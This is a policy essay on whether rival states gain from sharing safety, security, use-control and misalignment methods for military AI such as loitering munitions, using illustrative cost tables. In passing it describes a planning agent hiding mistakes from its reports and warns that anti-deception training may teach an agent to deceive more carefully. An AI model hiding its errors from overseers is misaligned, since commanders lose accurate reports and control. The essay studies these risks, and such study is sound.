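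As a rule of thumb for weighing safety against the rival's military gain, Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". He is writing about advanced AI in general. For weapons, the answer depends on how much the offering state already expects to lose from attacks and from failures. Suppose it expects a loss of 100 from the rival's weapons when they work as intended, and 2% more capability raises that loss by 2%. The technique then adds 2 to the expected loss. Making the weapons 25% safer outweighs this only if the offering state expects to lose more than 8 from accidents and other failures. That may well be true in peacetime along a contested border, but in a war the deliberate attacks would probably matter far more.

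### The case for each ground

Accidents seem the obvious place to start, because every army has them, officers can discuss them without suspecting one another, and most of the useful knowledge is in textbooks. Rivals already cooperate on civilian accidents. After a Boeing airliner crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators helped the Chinese recover data from its flight recorders. An army is unlikely to hand over the recorder from a loitering munition, but it could use the same methods of investigation.

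Owners find and fix frequent faults without help, so foreign help adds most against rare ones. Even if accidents cause the most harm in total, a rival may be able to prevent only a fairly small part of it, unless a rare fault would start a war.

The risk of theft by a third party gives rivals a common enemy. If a militia needs only one copy of a planning agent, it will look for one wherever security is weakest. Suppose it has an independent 10% chance of stealing a copy from each of two states, and so a 19% chance of getting at least one. If one state cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, almost all of it from the other state. Helping the other state reach 1% as well brings the total to about 2%. A state therefore gains more from improvements in its rival's security as its own security improves.

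Security gives a rival reason to welcome help only if the would-be thief is a militia and not the state offering the help. The rival has little to lose from good general advice on security, but it will wonder what the advice leaves out.

Use control protects the person who decides whether to accept help. A ruler may neglect his conscripts' safety for years and still act quickly to protect himself.

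The rulers of Russia and China, America's main rivals, have both had recent reason to worry about whether their own forces will obey them. In June 2023 the Wagner group, a private army that the Russian state had armed, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column toward Moscow. It shot down several Russian aircraft before its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march. A government that arms such a group has a strong reason to want the weapons to stop working if the group rebels. In October 2025 China's Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official accusations were mainly about corruption, so they are weak evidence of a plot, but a leader who thinks his generals are corrupt may also not trust them to control drones.

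The main objection is that the help could give a foreign state hidden access, and a ruler who fears a coup has even more reason to fear a switch under foreign control. The state offering help may also hesitate, because it would be helping an unfriendly ruler stay in power when some of his possible successors might be easier to deal with. But a mutiny in a nuclear power can let anyone take control of its weapons, a risk that even Western governments that disliked Vladimir Putin had to consider during Prigozhin's march.

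No government gains from a misaligned military AI, and its owner may be unable to fix it alone. Sheehan points out that even leading scientists in the United States and China don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Research on the safety of advanced AI has a longer history in the United States than in China, so American researchers may have something to contribute, but Sheehan thinks the next breakthrough could just as well come from China.

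But the value of help depends on how likely the rival thinks the failure is. Suppose a scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 20% and a general puts it at 1%. The disaster would do 50 units of harm, and a shared method would remove a tenth of the risk under either estimate. The method is then worth 1 unit by the scientist's estimate but only 0.05 by the general's, so the general wouldn't gain from using even an article if doing so set him back 0.2 units. Letting him watch his own agent hide buses from its reports might do more to change his mind than a better method would.

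Immature methods can also do damage, because training an agent not to deceive may teach it to deceive more carefully. The help would then increase the risk while the owner believes the risk has fallen. Monitors, the systems that supervise AI, seem a safer subject for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing them doesn't carry the same risks as testing the AI itself, including the risk of improving a rival's capabilities.

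### When safer weapons spread further

All of this assumes that the owner keeps the same number of weapons at the same readiness after it gets help. American policymakers doubted that Pakistan would, and the same doubt applies to military AI on all four grounds.

In the earlier example, arming ten times as many brigades canceled the lock's whole benefit, and an owner might arm that many. Suppose the tenth brigade with loitering munitions adds a tenth as much military value as the first, and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much. The owner keeps arming brigades until the next one's military value would no longer exceed the harm from the accidents it would cause. If foreign help cuts each brigade's accident risk to a tenth of what it was, the owner arms ten times as many brigades.

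The result depends on how fast the value of extra brigades falls. If the tenth brigade adds only a hundredth as much as the first, the same improvement leads the owner to arm about three times as many brigades, and accidents fall by about two-thirds. Most armies also face limits on money, factories and trained people, so fear of accidents is rarely the only thing holding them back. Studies of car safety rules give some reason for optimism, since they have mostly found that more dangerous driving offsets only part of the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued earlier, in 1975, that drivers responded to American rules by driving so much more dangerously that deaths did not fall.

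The phases in Feaver and Niou's models suggest that timing matters too. Help given before deployment may remove the last obstacle to deploying the weapons. Once the owner has armed every brigade it can afford to arm, better control can encourage little further deployment. The offering state should therefore be more willing to help with weapons already in the field, although by then they may have had a fault for years.

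The kind of help also matters. A warning that agents trained in a certain way hide their mistakes will probably make a general trust his agent less, so he may deploy fewer munitions. A cutoff that cancels some legitimate attacks makes each munition less valuable, which discourages him from buying more. The problem is worst when help makes a weapon both safer and more useful, because the owner then has two reasons to expand his arsenal.

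Leaving a rival's weapons dangerous to discourage their use seems unwise, because the rival may underestimate the danger and deploy them anyway, and people across the border would suffer. But the rival is likely to use safer weapons more widely, and the offering state has to count that expansion as part of the rival's military gain. In some cases, that will be enough to rule out an offer.

### The order for each state

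To compare the four grounds, the figures below assume that, on every ground, the offering state publishes general methods and the receiving state loses 0.2 by using them. The figures are invented, but their relative sizes are based on the arguments above.

For the receiving state, use control comes first:

| Ground | Loss from failure | Fall in its chance | Worth | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
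| Use control | 100 | 1 point | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Misalignment | 50 | 1 point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 4 | 10 points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Security against third parties | 20 | 1.5 points | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The figure for use control is large because the ruler is assumed to care most about his own survival. If he trusts his officers, published methods might reduce the chance of a mutiny by only 0.2 points, which would move use control from first place to last. An elected government with a loyal army might well be in that position. Use control also comes last if the ruler can get only a supplied lock, which has a net gain of −1, and it loses more than any other ground when help takes the wrong form.

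Misalignment becomes the strongest reason if the ruler comes to believe that a disaster would do him more than 100 in harm, making it worse than a coup. Some AI researchers think it could be much worse, since a coup at least leaves a country to govern. For the skeptical general, misalignment drops to last because he doesn't expect the disaster to happen.

The offering state has a different order, because what counts is how much of the harm crosses the border:

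| Ground | Spillover from failure | Fall in its chance | Worth | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50 | 1 point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Use control | 30 | 1 point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 2 | 10 points | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Security against third parties | 20 | 1.5 points | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Misalignment ranks first because an agent that goes wrong can do as much damage abroad as at home, and may direct many weapons at once. Its estimate is the least certain in either table. If the published methods reduce the chance of failure by less than 0.8 points, misalignment ranks below use control, and if they reduce it by less than 0.4 points, help with misalignment isn't worth offering. Nobody knows whether current methods would achieve even a 0.4-point reduction in a military system.

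Security ranks last for the offering state because helping with it also reduces opportunities for that state's own spies. But if the likely intruder wants to start a war between the two states, the spillover could be 60 instead of 20, which would raise the net gain to 0.6, higher than for any other ground in the table. Accidents could also matter more along a contested frontier, where the average accident might do the offering state a harm of 6 instead of 2. That would raise the net gain from 0.1 to 0.5.

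On these figures, a rival has the strongest reason to welcome help with use control, provided its own engineers can read, check and build what is offered. The offering state has a somewhat stronger reason to work on misalignment than on use control, but only if it has something useful to give. Neither ranking matches the nuclear record, in which safety and security led to the most completed transfers, partly because fences and blankets were easier to share than locks. Published software methods are easier to share than any of this equipment.

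Some help would also serve both leading grounds. A disarm signal that bypasses the planning agent stops munitions a rebellious commander has released, as well as munitions the agent has sent after the wrong vehicles. A ruler who installs it because he fears his colonels also gets some protection against misalignment, even if he thinks the scientists are exaggerating the risk.
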